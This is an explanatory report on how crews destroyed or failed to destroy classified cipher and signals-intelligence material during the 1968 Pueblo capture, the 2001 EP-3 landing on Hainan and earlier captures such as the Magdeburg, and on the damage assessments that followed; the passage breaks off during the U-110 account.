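The Navy ranks an accurate report second in importance only to the destruction itself. The report lists what the unit destroyed, how it did so, how complete the destruction was, and what the unit presumes was compromised. Headquarters uses the report to decide which keys to replace, so a crew that reports a half-burned code book as destroyed may leave other units using codes that the captor can read. Boak found that first reports rarely gave an accurate picture of the destruction, and that the NSA's first reactions were usually wrong, too optimistic about as often as too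 pessimistic. NSA analysts sometimes kept a case open for many months while they interviewed witnesses and examined the remains in a laboratory.

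## The capture of USS Pueblo in 1968

USS Pueblo was a small wartime cargo ship that the US Navy had cheaply converted to collect signals intelligence. In January 1968 it left Japan on its first mission, to listen to North Korean radio and radar from international waters. The Soviet Union and the United States generally left each other's spy ships alone. *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)* (Cox, 2018) explains that the planners wrongly assumed North Korea would do the same. They rated the threat low and rehearsed no plan for helping the ship.

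### From the first approach to the boarding

A North Korean submarine chaser approached shortly before noon on 23 January, when the Pueblo was 15.8 miles from the nearest land. Three torpedo boats and two fighter jets followed half an hour later, according to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *USS PUEBLO Assault*. The captain, Lloyd Bucher, manoeuvred and stalled for just over two hours. He foiled one boarding attempt and tried to leave the area, but his ship was far slower than the North Korean vessels. According to Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog, the crew reported at 1:28 that the North Koreans intended to fire, and asked for help at 2:10. At 2:25 they reported that they had orders to stop and had not finished destroying their material.

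The North Koreans fired 57-millimetre shells and more than a thousand machine-gun rounds, wounding ten men, one of them fatally. Bucher followed a submarine chaser towards port but stopped just outside territorial waters to give his crew more time to destroy sensitive material. The North Koreans fired again, and at about 2:30 a boarding party closed in.

The NSA's final review from 1969, *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo*, found that the crew was ordered to prepare for destruction fairly early but to begin only when the North Koreans opened fire. Men in the research room, which held the intercept equipment, had started five or six minutes before the order to begin reached them. The destruction lasted 20 to 40 minutes out of roughly 150, so at least 110 minutes went unused before it began.

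Bucher had instructions not to provoke an incident, and he put off calling the crew to battle stations. The destruction plan assumed that everyone was already at those stations, so when he ordered the destruction, the people it relied on were not in place. Better linguists might have given him more warning. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015) cites the NSA's view that qualified Korean speakers would have understood from the patrol boats' radio traffic, 20 minutes before the first shots, that the boats were moving into position to fire. Starting the destruction then would have doubled a 20-minute effort or lengthened a 40-minute one by half.

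### What the crew destroyed

The signals intelligence detachment tried to burn papers in two or three trash cans. Smoke filled their rooms, so they had to move the cans to the open deck, according to the NSA's *Cryptologic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo, Vol. I*. They stuffed other papers into weighted bags and, when those ran out, into laundry bags and mattress covers. They threw only one bag overboard, because gunfire stopped them and the water was just 34 fathoms (62 metres) deep, while they believed that Navy rules required 100 fathoms. They tore up more papers and scattered them in the passageway to burn, but never burned them. Some full bags were still in the passageway when the North Koreans boarded.

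Even the material the crew threw overboard may have been recoverable, because the water was shallow. In August 1968 the CIA reported that North Korean divers had retrieved jettisoned gear, according to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025).

The NSA estimated that North Korea obtained 50 to 80 percent of the ship's classified documents. The range is wide because nobody knew how much of the torn paper the captors could piece together. The ship had carried about 400 signals intelligence documents and some 8,000 messages copied from a naval intelligence broadcast. Many of the messages concerned Southeast Asia and had nothing to do with the ship's mission. Other papers revealed gaps in American knowledge by listing what analysts still wanted to find out about Soviet, Chinese and North Korean signals.

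The NSA feared that the loss of these secrets might lead the countries concerned to make damaging changes to their communications over the next ten years. North Korea did change its communications security afterwards, according to *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* from DVIDS, a US military news service. However, the NSA warned that it would be very hard to attribute any particular change to the Pueblo's capture, because most countries' communications were changing anyway.

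The crew did even worse with the intercept equipment, destroying only about 5 percent of it beyond repair or usefulness. Up to eleven men were trying to use fire axes, sledgehammers, small hammers and chair legs in a small room. Wrecking the front panels locked the equipment into its racks, so when the men realised that the insides were largely undamaged, they could not pull the units out to finish the job.

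The 5 percent figure somewhat overstates the loss, because the individual receivers were not secret. The secret was how the detachment combined them and which signals it pursued with each combination. The North Koreans could learn this from captured papers and from the crew, so the NSA thought damaging the equipment had made almost no difference.

All these estimates rest on interviews with the crew, which began on 26 December 1968, after eleven months of captivity. The investigators could not inspect the ship. Some men said that the equipment looked thoroughly smashed, perhaps because they had seen it only from the front. Others disagreed about who had burned what. The NSA assumed that the captor had all keys that were not positively identified as destroyed, so the real loss of keys may have been smaller than reported.

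The NSA was too optimistic at first. Its early assessment, *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, inferred from the ship's messages that the crew had destroyed most, and perhaps all, of the keys.

### Why so much survived

The ship was carrying far more documents than it needed. Several offices had supplied them independently, and some sent duplicates. The crew lived aboard, so the ship also held their personnel files and training papers. At least eight technicians had brought notebooks with highly classified notes, some from earlier postings. The NSA thought these notebooks were probably the most damaging of the items that nobody had inventoried.

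The naval command in Japan had ordered the ship to unload unnecessary cipher material before it sailed. But it also told the crew to keep four KG-14 cipher machines that they could not use, because the ship no longer had keys for them. During the attack, men spent time knocking components off the circuit boards of all four.

Nobody had the job of emptying the safes that held most of the keys, although keys come first on the standard priority lists. According to the NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo, AGER-2*, the custodian of the keys spent about ten minutes elsewhere before he went to the safes. Sailors with battle stations nearby helped him, but they did not know what the papers were, which is one reason the NSA could not establish what they had burned. The work practically stopped when North Korean fire wounded several of them. Despite the late start, the crew still had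 about 30 minutes before the boarding, but they destroyed few of the remaining keys in that time.

The crew's equipment for burning paper was also poor. Bucher had bought an incinerator with money from the ship's recreation fund because the Navy would not pay for one. The incinerator was exposed to gunfire and could not burn thick publications quickly. The NSA noted that automatic explosive charges were possible in theory but considered them too dangerous aboard a ship.

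The crew had no training in destruction before the voyage, according to the NSA's *The TRS Program Part II*, a short history of the spy ships. At sea, heavy weather kept most of them in their bunks when they were not on watch or chipping ice, which left little opportunity for drills.

The NSA concluded that the damage to American ciphers would have been negligible if the ship had carried only authorised material and the crew had practised destroying it. This is plausible for the keys. The authorised keys for the main machines were 15 single-page lists and six books of punched cards, which two people who knew where to find them could probably have burned in the time available. A drill would have helped less with the 400 intelligence documents, because the men would still have had only a few trash cans and too few weighted bags.

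### Machines without keys, and keys without an owner

The crew tried to destroy ten cipher machines of four types:

| Machine | Number | What the crew did | What the NSA knew of earlier losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-47, an older rotor machine | 1 | Smashed it and its rotors | The Soviet Union very probably had the details already |
| KW-7, for teleprinter messages | 2 | Smashed one, removed most circuit boards from the other | Eight lost in Southeast Asia, four of them presumed compromised |
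| KWR-37, for receiving broadcasts | 3 | Broke up secret circuit boards, left one cabinet almost intact | No reported compromise, though 13 allies had access to the type |
| KG-14, an addition to the KWR-37 | 4 | Knocked parts off the boards, left two cases untouched | No known compromise, and only three allies had access |

The crew reached the second KW-7 only after the North Koreans had boarded. They could not find a hammer, so they threw its circuit boards against the wall. They also did not destroy the spare parts, partly because two of the kits were under the desk where an operator was still exchanging messages with Japan over the ship's last link to headquarters. The NSA thought it highly probable that North Korea could use the spares to assemble at least one working machine of each type except the KL-47.

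Even so, the NSA rated the threat the lost machines posed to American messages as somewhere between zero and minimal, because it had designed the machines on Kerckhoffs's principle. On 24 January the United States told everyone who shared the Pueblo's keys for the main machines to stop using those keys, and it replaced the keys for later months.

The greater exposure came from used keys for November and December 1967 that were still aboard. The Navy had mailed the ship an authorisation to destroy them, but the post office returned it as undeliverable. The custodian should have destroyed the keys by the Navy's usual deadline anyway. In January 1968 officials assumed he had, so nobody reviewed the messages sent in those two months.

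The NSA's estimates show how much this mistake exposed. The November keys covered about 65,000 messages broadcast to ships through KWR-37 equipment and 21,000 through the KG-14. The intelligence broadcast carried about 27,000 over the two months, and KL-47 users sent about 4,100:

65,000 + 21,000 + 27,000 + 4,100 ≈ 117,000 messages.

This leaves out the KW-7 traffic, which nobody had counted but which the Navy described as "high" on most of the affected networks.

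The NSA doubted that North Korea had recorded messages on such a scale, but the Soviet Union was recording American traffic in huge quantities. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director, wrote in the agency's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969) that the recordings would be useful only if they preserved the exact timing. By the time the crew came home and the NSA learned about the old keys, much of the American record of the broadcasts was gone, so the agency could no longer find out what the 117,000 messages would have revealed.

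### What the interrogators learned

North Korea also held the technicians who maintained the cipher machines. It brought in an electronics expert, who interrupted them when they explained something he already knew. One technician at first drew diagrams of the KW-7 with errors and omissions. In later sessions the expert pointed these out and told him to draw better ones. When the technician claimed to have forgotten how the machine generated its key stream, the expert showed him the diagram from a captured manual and asked him to explain it. The crew had torn up about half of the maintenance manuals but burned none.

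The captured personnel files helped the interrogators decide whom to question about what, and made it difficult for the men to plead ignorance. Some technicians went through as many as 20 sessions, according to a history that Mobley cites. The North Koreans also tortured members of the crew.

The NSA estimated that the interrogations saved North Korea three to six months of technical analysis, though it acknowledged that the figure was hard to judge. Most of this saving came from the maintenance technicians. The machine operators could add little to the simple written instructions, which the North Koreans presumably had. The NSA thought that the captors could eventually have learned everything the technicians told them by studying the machines and manuals. Having the hardware was a much bigger advantage. The NSA believed that having the KG-14 spared the Soviet Union years of work deducing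 its design from intercepted messages.

### John Walker's keys

The NSA's reassuring judgement about the machines held only if the captor did not obtain keys. The agency thought communist countries were unlikely to get them, but Tordella warned that knowledge of the machines would "greatly facilitate" the use of any keys an opponent acquired secretly. When he signed that report in July 1969, the Soviet Union had been buying American keys for about a year and a half.

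The seller was John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who had walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967. According to Station HYPO, he left a package of KW-7 keys for the Soviets in the Virginia countryside in early January 1968, shortly before the Pueblo's capture. He later recruited his son, his brother and a friend. The ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher American naval messages for 17 years, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers*.

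The captured machines' contribution is less certain. Crypto Museum's *USS Pueblo* attributes the decryption of well over a million messages to Walker's keys combined with knowledge from the ship. A 1992 internal NSA history, quoted by Unredacted, concluded that the Soviets "had everything they needed" to read certain naval communications. Neither statement separates what came from the ship from what the Soviets already had. In 1969 the NSA had no firm evidence that North Korea had shared the captured material with Moscow, but thought it reasonable to assume that it had.

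Bucher argued in 2001 that the Soviets did not need his ship. The mailing-list post *USS Pueblo and crypto* calls this a strong case and adds that a related American machine in the NSA's own museum was a gift from North Vietnam. The argument is convincing for the KL-47 and fairly convincing for the KW-7, given the earlier losses. It is weaker for the KG-14, since the NSA knew of no earlier loss and only three allies had access to it. Even for the KW-7, the Pueblo's capture was the only loss the NSA could fully confirm, and the only one that came with manuals and explanations from technicians.

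According to some sources cited by Crypto Museum, Walker supplied only keys that were at least two months old, which he was supposed to have destroyed. The Soviets could still have used these to read messages they had recorded, just as they could have used the Pueblo's November keys. But Crypto Museum also claims that decrypted messages often gave the Soviets advance knowledge of American bombing raids in Vietnam, which old keys would not explain.

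People also disagree about whether the Soviet Union had the ship captured for its machines. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, suggested this in his memoirs. According to Christensen's *Review of Act of War*, a 1999 television documentary based on an interview with him presented it as a conclusion, which astonished the Pueblo's crew. Laura Heath, an Army major who wrote a thesis on Walker in 2001, also thought the capture was probably connected with his spying, Crypto Museum reports. Her thesis examined why the Navy's system for broadcasting to ships, for which the Pueblo carried its KWR-37s, was so "completely defenseless against one rogue sailor", according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*.

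The evidence for a Soviet plot is weak. Cox finds that most credible evidence shows the Soviets were surprised by the capture and unhappy about it, and the NSA's history of the spy ships reports no proof that they were involved. North Korea also had its own motive. Mobley thinks that its leaders probably began considering a seizure after the Pueblo's sister ship, USS Banner, patrolled the coast in 1967. That was about a year before the capture and well before Walker approached the embassy. During the attack, the Pueblo's hull number confused North Korean sailors, probably because they were expecting the Banner.

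The Soviets could have benefited from the capture even if they did not arrange it. They had Walker's keys and, according to the NSA, the means to record the traffic. If North Korea passed on what it learned, the Pueblo probably saved them a lot of work on the KG-14 and the KWR-37 and less on the other two machines. The machines were of little use without keys, as the NSA judged, but it was wrong to consider the loss of keys unlikely.

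### What the Navy and the NSA changed

The NSA did not rush to replace the captured types of machine. Howard Barlow, its head of communications security, told the Pentagon in February 1969 that the agency expected to lose tactical equipment occasionally and relied on daily key changes, according to the NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*. The agency did not yet know that Walker was selling the keys. New machines would have reduced the value of what North Korea had captured, but Walker might have sold the manuals for those too.

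The reforms mostly concerned documents. The NSA began reviewing the signals intelligence documents on all ships, aircraft and other mobile platforms, so that each carried only what its mission required. A group working for the US Intelligence Board, which coordinated the intelligence agencies, recommended smaller holdings in exposed places, adequate destruction procedures, and training in how to endure captivity. By September 1969, a board group had decided that the existing directive on exposed areas was good enough. Units had not strictly followed it, so the group called for tighter enforcement.

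The Navy also had to settle who was in charge of the secrets aboard. Bucher was not allowed to know everything in the research room, and he relied on assurances that the destruction was going well. Cox describes this unclear division of authority between the captain and the head of the detachment as a significant lesson of the incident.

A Navy court of inquiry recommended courts-martial for both men, partly for not preparing for destruction and not completing it. The secretary of the Navy, John Chafee, dismissed all the charges in May 1969. He thought the crew had suffered enough and that officials at every level had assumed nobody would seize a ship on the high seas.

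The United States cancelled the spy-ship program in October 1969. The ships had become expensive to maintain and hard to protect, and according to the NSA's history, the loss of the Pueblo contributed to the cancellation but did not directly cause it. Aircraft continued to carry secret documents and equipment close to hostile coasts, and Cox notes that the Navy had to relearn many of the lessons about emergency destruction when the EP-3 landed on Hainan in 2001.

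## The EP-3 landing on Hainan in 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 over the South China Sea, and the American crew had to get rid of sensitive material while expecting their aircraft to crash. Like the Pueblo's crew, they were carrying more of it than they needed and had hardly practised destroying it. Even so, the loss of their cipher material did little damage, considerably less than the loss of their analysis software.

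The main source is the joint report that the U.S. Navy and NSA completed in July 2001. Its team studied the records of the crew's first debriefings, interviewed the whole crew again, examined the returned aircraft and re-enacted some of the destruction in a laboratory. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the report, and journalists published it in 2017 alongside The Intercept's *Burn After Reading*, which adds interviews with the pilot and another crew member.

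### Fifty-five minutes

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0105 | The fighter hits a propeller, and the EP-3 rolls almost upside down and falls |
| 0113 | The crew send a distress call by secure satellite radio |
| 0134 | The aircraft lands at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan |
| 0141 | The crew report the landing by secure radio |
| about 0200 | The crew leave the aircraft |

China's published times differ by only a minute or two. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) gives them as the equivalent of 0107 for the collision and 0133 for the landing. A crew member told The Intercept that the crew had about 20 minutes to destroy material, which fits the 21 minutes between the distress call and the landing. The Intercept's own figure of about 40 minutes from collision to landing fits neither set of times.

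The pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, first ordered the crew to prepare to bail out. Once he had partial control, he told them to prepare to ditch the aircraft in the water and to begin emergency destruction. He then decided that the aircraft could probably reach land and headed for the nearest airfield.

Some former officers thought Osborn should have ditched at sea, which would have sunk the equipment, or flown to Vietnam. Osborn told The Intercept that ditching would have killed everyone. He had no flaps to slow the aircraft, his instruments had failed, and he was 30,000 pounds (13,600 kilograms) over the normal landing weight. Vietnam was about 180 miles from the collision, or about 40 minutes at his speed, and he believed the aircraft was coming apart. The squadron's destruction plan put the crew's safety first, and the joint team praised his decision.

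### What happened to the keys

The navigator gathered most of the keys and codebooks into a locking aluminium box. Someone took the box from her and used it as a hammer, and it sprang open and scattered its contents around the cabin. The crew repacked it. The senior evaluator, the officer in charge of intelligence collection, then threw it out of a hatch above the right wing while three others held on to him so that the rushing air would not pull him out.

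The U.S. Navy and NSA team estimated that about 95 percent of the keys and codebooks left the aircraft this way. The objects were small and fell over a wide area, so China had very little chance of finding them.

The crew also zeroized the sixteen cipher machines that stayed aboard. The team considered this completely effective because the machines overwrite the key several times. But sixteen paper keys and codes also stayed aboard, most of them for 31 March and 1 April, and several for the same types of machine. The crew had torn up the paper by hand, and the team found that China had kept some of the pieces.

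The squadron owned electronic loaders that hold many keys and erase them quickly. With one aboard, the crew could have left the paper tape at their base, but they had not brought any. They were carrying spare cipher machines and nearly a month's worth of keys and codebook pages that would not come into use until well after the flight.

### Fifteen hours for most keys, eleven days for one

NSA staff first asked their representatives in Okinawa, where the flight had started, what the aircraft was carrying, but an accurate list was hard to get quickly. On the day of the landing, NSA staff told the authorities responsible for each cryptographic key to replace it, and checked that new keys were already in the region or could be made and delivered quickly. They sent the new keys by radio where possible. Within 15 hours they had replaced every key except the worldwide one for the Global Positioning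 System (GPS).

The other keys served networks in the Pacific, but the GPS key had about 250,000 users worldwide, including some in foreign forces. All of them needed the new key before the old one could be retired. US Space Command, which controlled the key, had never before replaced it worldwide. Experience from operations in Europe during the previous two years helped, but the work still took until 12 April. The command's main lesson was to store the next editions of the key near the users in advance.

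A widely shared key is slow to replace and also more likely to need replacing. As an invented example, suppose each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of losing the key to a captor. The 250,000 users of a worldwide key would then expect

250,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2.5 losses a year,

while a network of 50 users would expect one loss in 2,000 years. Storing future keys in advance shortens the replacement but gives a captor more to find. The stock is safer in a guarded depot than aboard an aircraft like the EP-3.

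### Computers, screens and a blunt axe

The crew had brought six portable computers aboard. Their fates varied:

| Computer | What the crew did | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Three laptops for radar intelligence | Hit them with an axe and threw two out | The third laptop's drive survived |
| Communications supervisor's laptop | Hit it with an axe | Recovery of the data very unlikely |
| Rugged computer with analysis software | Threw it on the floor | All data readable |
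| Laptop with analysis software | Stowed it in the galley | All data readable |

The aircraft carried no shredder or other destruction tools. The axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches (40 centimetres) long, meant for cutting a way out after a crash. The rugged computer's drive was removable, but a key lock held it in place. The team later recommended a bolt that a person could release by hand.

Several people attacked the equipment built into the aircraft, concentrating on the screens and controls, which were fragile and within reach. They left the tuners and signal processors behind these undamaged. The crew member interviewed by The Intercept had smashed screens while others tore out wires, and he thought they had wrecked the inside of the aircraft as thoroughly as they could. But the screens stored no secret information, and the U.S. Navy and NSA team thought a competent engineer could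 work around the damage.

Most of this built-in equipment contained no sensitive technology. Destroying all of it would have protected less than throwing out the two computers with the analysis software.

### Re-enacting the destruction

China returned the drives from both analysis computers shattered. If the crew had broken them, China had learned nothing from them. To find out whether the crew had broken them, the team had the Aberdeen Test Center re-enact what the crew remembered doing.

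The testers used the same or similar models and rebuilt the floor, chairs and tabletops that the crew had hit the originals against. They measured the shocks with instruments. After each stage they put in a new drive, so they could tell which blows had caused any damage.

They lifted the rugged computer to about five feet (1.5 metres) and threw it down, once with one drive installed and four times with another. It landed on its bottom or back edge, and on the first throw it hit the edge nearest the drive. They dropped one laptop from a table so that it bounced off a chair, and slammed the other's screen against a tabletop. The plan then called for a person weighing 180 to 200 pounds (82 to 91 kilograms) to stamp on each laptop until it broke into pieces.

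The throws did not damage the rugged computer's drive, and the testers could not conclude that the data on any of the three machines was beyond recovery. A laptop can evidently lose its screen and keyboard while its drive remains readable. Partly for this reason, the team believed that Chinese technicians had shattered the drives after copying them.

The tests were too small to show how often stamping fails. They used only a few drives, could not match the crew's force exactly, and left out the kicking and the axe blows. One of the substitute laptops also held its drive more firmly than the original had. The team relied mainly on the returned machines and treated the tests as supporting evidence.

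The laptop with the analysis software also shows how unreliable the crew's memories could be. The testers planned to stamp on a duplicate, presumably because someone had described stamping on the original. But the original came back without visible damage, and according to the team's final account it had been stowed in the galley. If China had kept it, American officials might have believed that the crew had destroyed it. The crew's first debriefings lasted 42 hours instead of the recommended minimum of 72, because officials wanted the crew home for Easter. The second round came more than 30 days later, when their recollections were less accurate.

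### Why the computers stayed aboard

The crew had taken off their headsets to put on helmets and parachutes, and could then barely hear each other or the loudspeakers over the noise of the damaged aircraft. Most did not plug their helmets into the intercom, because the cords would have kept them from moving around. Three groups carried out the destruction separately, with nobody in charge of all three.

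The senior evaluator was supposed to lead the work, but he was swinging the axe and throwing things out of the hatch. He learned from Osborn that they were going to land and did not tell the others. The officer responsible for communications intelligence still expected to ditch and chose not to throw his material out. His operators packed documents into leather satchels and shut them in a cabinet.

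The squadron's plan partly explains his choice. It called for letting secret material sink with the aircraft if the water was more than 6,000 feet (1,800 metres) deep, but destroying it for a landing in hostile territory. Several people saw the satchels going into the cabinet and thought they should go out of the hatch, but none challenged the decision. Many of the crew realised they were landing only when they saw land or heard the wheels come down.

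The crew had another chance to destroy sensitive material during the 26 minutes on the ground. Chinese soldiers, six to eight of them armed, surrounded the aircraft but did not point their weapons at the crew. The crew tore up loose papers and tapes. Osborn assumed that everything important was gone, and nobody searched the cabin or asked what was left. The communications intelligence officer knew that his computers were still aboard but did not tell Osborn.

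Only one of the 24 crew members had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. Fifteen had heard about the procedures in training but never practised them, and eight had received no training in them at all. The squadron required at least one drill during each deployment, but this crew had not held one. The communications intelligence operators belonged to a different command and trained in Japan, while the squadron trained in the United States. Full crews often met for the first time on their first mission together.

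The written plan was aboard, with a tear-off checklist for each person involved, but the senior evaluator decided that there was no time to fetch it. Its instructions were to shred, tear, throw out or chop up material, and they didn't cover where to hit a computer to destroy its drive. The national rules allowed any method that made material unusable and didn't recommend one for emergencies.

The same people prepared to bail out quickly and well. They had practised this often, and the crew member put the number of parachute drills at "about a million". Since they were in the same danger and state of shock during both tasks, the contrast is good evidence that drills help. It probably exaggerates how much they help, because putting on a parachute is simpler than deciding what to do with a cabin full of classified material.

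Poor coordination also endangered the flight. People hurriedly passed papers back from the cockpit for destruction, and the pilots' emergency checklists went with them.

### The radio they still needed

During the destruction, someone cut the power to the satellite voice radio, which erased the frequencies stored in it. The crew also destroyed the paper copy of the frequencies and the radio's paper keys. This left them with no working link to their headquarters while their damaged aircraft was still on its way to a Chinese airfield.

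The crew got through again after landing because the senior evaluator remembered a frequency and nobody had yet erased the key in the radio's cipher machine. They retuned the radio, reported that they were on the ground, and only then erased the key.

The team recommended that destruction plans name the communications equipment a crew should keep until the end. That list should include the frequencies as well as the key. The crew cannot call anyone without the frequencies, and an enemy who captured them would learn little that he could not find out by listening.

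Osborn did not use the restored link to ask for instructions. He thought the soldiers were becoming impatient, and he shut down the aircraft before senior commanders could join the conversation.

### Whether there was enough time

The U.S. Navy and NSA team concluded that the crew had time to throw out all the sensitive material. Investigators in a separate Navy investigation seem to have disagreed. They found no fault with the crew's performance and wrote that the destruction took place with "very little time prior to landing", according to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*, which reported on a censored version of their report released in 2003.

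Both findings can be right, because throwing a computer out is much faster than destroying it. Four computers and some packed documents remained aboard. If these made up 20 loads, and each took 30 seconds to carry to the hatch and throw out, the crew would have needed ten minutes. They had about 21 minutes between the distress call and the landing. They could not have thoroughly smashed the built-in equipment with one blunt hatchet, or torn every document into harmless pieces, in that time.

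But the joint team had the benefit of hindsight. The crew could not know they had 21 minutes, and some expected to hit the water at any moment. The crew needed to know beforehand which objects to throw out first, but nobody had told them.

### Designed for loss or expected to be destroyed

The joint report mainly argues that American agencies had planned for the loss of communications security (COMSEC) equipment but not of signals intelligence (SIGINT) equipment. Under the "no compromise" principle for SIGINT, crews would protect the material or destroy it. The team thought this principle dated from a time when the secrets were mostly in hardware and paper, whereas they were now increasingly in software.

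The team rated damage by how hard it would be to recover from. "Low" meant little or no damage, "medium" meant significant damage that would take a concerted effort to repair, and "high" meant damage beyond repair. The team rated the COMSEC loss low and the loss to tactical SIGINT, which is collected by aircraft and other mobile units, medium. Damage to overall American SIGINT against China was low because the aircraft carried nothing about the most sensitive national sources.

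These ratings fit the argument but do not prove it, because the crew also treated the two kinds of material differently. They threw out nearly all the keys but none of the three computers used for communications intelligence.

Imagining that the crew had done the opposite helps separate the two causes. If they had kept all the keys, China would have obtained many more, including nearly a month of future ones, but the NSA would have replaced those before they came into use. China could have read more of any traffic it had recorded under the current keys, though the damage would probably still have been limited. If the crew had thrown out the remaining computers and documents, they would have prevented most of the SIGINT damage. The team thought a better-trained crew would probably have avoided the loss completely.

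Because of differences in design, the crew's choices decided the SIGINT outcome but had much less effect on the COMSEC one. The team attributed the crew's mistakes mainly to poor training and to "systemic complacency" in the organisations that had sent the crew.

SIGINT agencies can copy only part of the COMSEC approach, because source code, like the weights of an AI model, can't be replaced the way a key can. The closest equivalent is to encrypt the drive so that the crew only has to erase its key. The team recommended developing this for laptops. It would have protected the laptop in the galley if someone had erased the key or shut the machine down before stowing it, but it would not have protected the satchels of paper.

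Other recommendations would reduce what a captor could find even if the crew destroyed nothing. The team wanted agencies to remove source code from software sent into the field, keep unnecessary documents off the aircraft, and give crews simpler programs suited to the mission. The analysis laptop on this flight had far more capability than the crew needed.

### Later doubts about the damage

The Navy and the NSA assessed their own losses only three months after the landing and without a complete inventory. They assumed the worst about what China would do with the material, which reduces the risk that they were too lenient. By July 2001 they had detected no change in Chinese communications that they could trace to the landing. Jeffrey Richelson, an intelligence historian, told The Intercept that it was too early to judge.

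The journalist Seymour Hersh suggested in *The Online Threat* (The New Yorker, 2010) that the loss was much greater. He reported that in late 2008 the NSA picked up a large volume of Chinese transmissions containing intercepted American communications, including details of planned naval movements. A former CIA official told him that the head of US Pacific Command then held a series of urgent meetings. Officials worried that China had reverse-engineered technology from the EP-3.

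The Intercept pointed out that Hersh did not explain why anyone connected the intercepts with the aircraft. The connection is also hard to reconcile with how the cipher machines worked. The keys from 2001 were long out of use by 2008, so China would have needed the 2008 keys or a weakness in the machines to read messages that year. Studying the captured machines could have revealed such a weakness, but Hersh gave no evidence that it did. China also may not have kept the machines. *The equipment aboard an EP-3E electronic surveillance plane* (2017) notes that the joint report leaves unclear whether they came back with the aircraft.

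### The search for a faster method

The U.S. Navy and NSA team visited other units that collected signals near an enemy and found no method that would suit them all. The Air Force's RC-135 aircraft had a software command that overwrote every disk in its drives, but this took about three hours. If the EP-3's crew had started such a command at the distress call, it would have been about a quarter finished when they left the aircraft. The Air Force wanted to cut the time to under 30 minutes. A 30-minute overwrite started at the distress call would have finished nine minutes after the landing, if the power stayed on.

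Small teams had an easier task because they carried less. An Air Force special operations crew usually had one person with SIGINT material, who brought two laptops and one reference aid printed on water-soluble paper. In an emergency he was to clear the laptops, then destroy their drives with a pistol or an axe. Army and Marine teams on the ground could use thermite grenades, which burn hot enough to melt equipment but would be disastrous in flight.

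The EP-3 landing also led the defence contractor L-3 and the Georgia Tech Research Institute to look for a way to erase disks in flight. Georgia Tech's *Fail-Safe Techniques Erase Magnetic Storage Media* describes the three-year project. The device had to work without the aircraft's power, give off no flame or harmful gas, and be hard to set off by accident. The researchers tried burning disks with thermite, crushing them and attacking them with chemicals. Heat left data on some diskettes and produced fire and gases, so they chose permanent magnets.

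The researchers cut up small drives, exposed the pieces to magnetic fields of different strengths, and checked for any remaining pattern with a magnetic force microscope. Getting through the drives' metal cases took fields comparable to a hospital MRI scanner's, and some of the magnets weighed as much as 125 pounds (57 kilograms). About four years after the landing, the prototypes could erase tapes, floppy disks and small hard drives. The researchers had yet to deal with large drives in thick steel holders. A crew member would still have to twist a knob and pull some types of drive through the magnetic field by hand, one at a time.

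## Other captures and what the owners did after the loss

The crews of the Pueblo and the EP-3 had some warning and destroyed part of what they carried. Some other owners lost equipment before they could destroy any of it, while others had time to blow up almost all of it. The six cases below run from the First World War to the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026.

| Case | Warning | Destroyed | Survived | Captor's gain |
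|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cruiser Magdeburg, 1914 | The time between running aground and the arrival of Russian ships | Forward part of the ship | Codebooks | Germany's main naval code |
| German merchant ship Hobart, 1914 | Almost none | Nothing important | Codebook | A second German code |
| German submarine U-110, 1941 | Minutes | Nothing | Cipher machine, codebooks, charts | Keys for the next three months |
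| US embassy in Tehran, 1979 | Two weeks of general warning, and a short time on the day | Some paper | Intact files and shredded strips | About 11,000 documents |
| US RQ-170 drone in Iran, 2011 | No crew aboard | Some data, by Iran's account | Nearly the whole aircraft | Its shape; the rest is disputed |
| US aircraft near Isfahan, 2026 | US forces chose the moment | Two transport planes, three or four helicopters | Wreckage, apparently including engines | Nothing demonstrated |

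### The German codebooks of 1914

The Magdeburg ran aground off the Estonian coast on 26 August 1914. Her crew blew up the forward section, but Russian cruisers arrived before they could finish, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1914* (2024). The Russians found the SKM, the German navy's signal book, and gave a copy to Britain. The National Archives' catalogue entry *Signal code book* records that copy number 151 reached Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking section, in October.

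How the book survived is uncertain. jproc.ca's *German SKM Code* repeats a story that a dead signalman washed ashore clutching it, while Naval Gazing (2022) attributes its survival to the confusion of the attack. Either way, the explosives wrecked part of the ship without destroying every codebook. A navy that numbers its codebooks can account for each one only if a survivor knows what happened to it.

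The Hobart's captain had even less chance to destroy his secret papers. Australians came aboard posing as quarantine inspectors and caught him trying to get rid of them, Naval Gazing recounts. They took the HVB, a code for merchant ships that submarines and Zeppelins also used. A plan to begin destruction when the enemy appears is of little use if the crew doesn't recognize the enemy.

The Australians took some time to realise what they had, and the HVB did not reach London until late October. Germany therefore had about two months to make the book nearly worthless to London by changing the code. But the Germans did not know that the Russians had the Magdeburg's books either, and they kept using the SKM. Replacing a codebook is also much more work than replacing a key, because the navy must compile, print and deliver a new one to every ship, so an admiral who only suspects a loss has a strong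 motive to hope that the book sank.

### U-110 and the sinking that came too late

On 9 May 1941, British escorts forced the German submarine U-110 to the surface with depth charges. HMS Bulldog turned to ram it, and U-110's captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, ordered his crew to abandon ship. Bulldog's commander then decided to capture the submarine instead, according to an account published by the University of Oxford.

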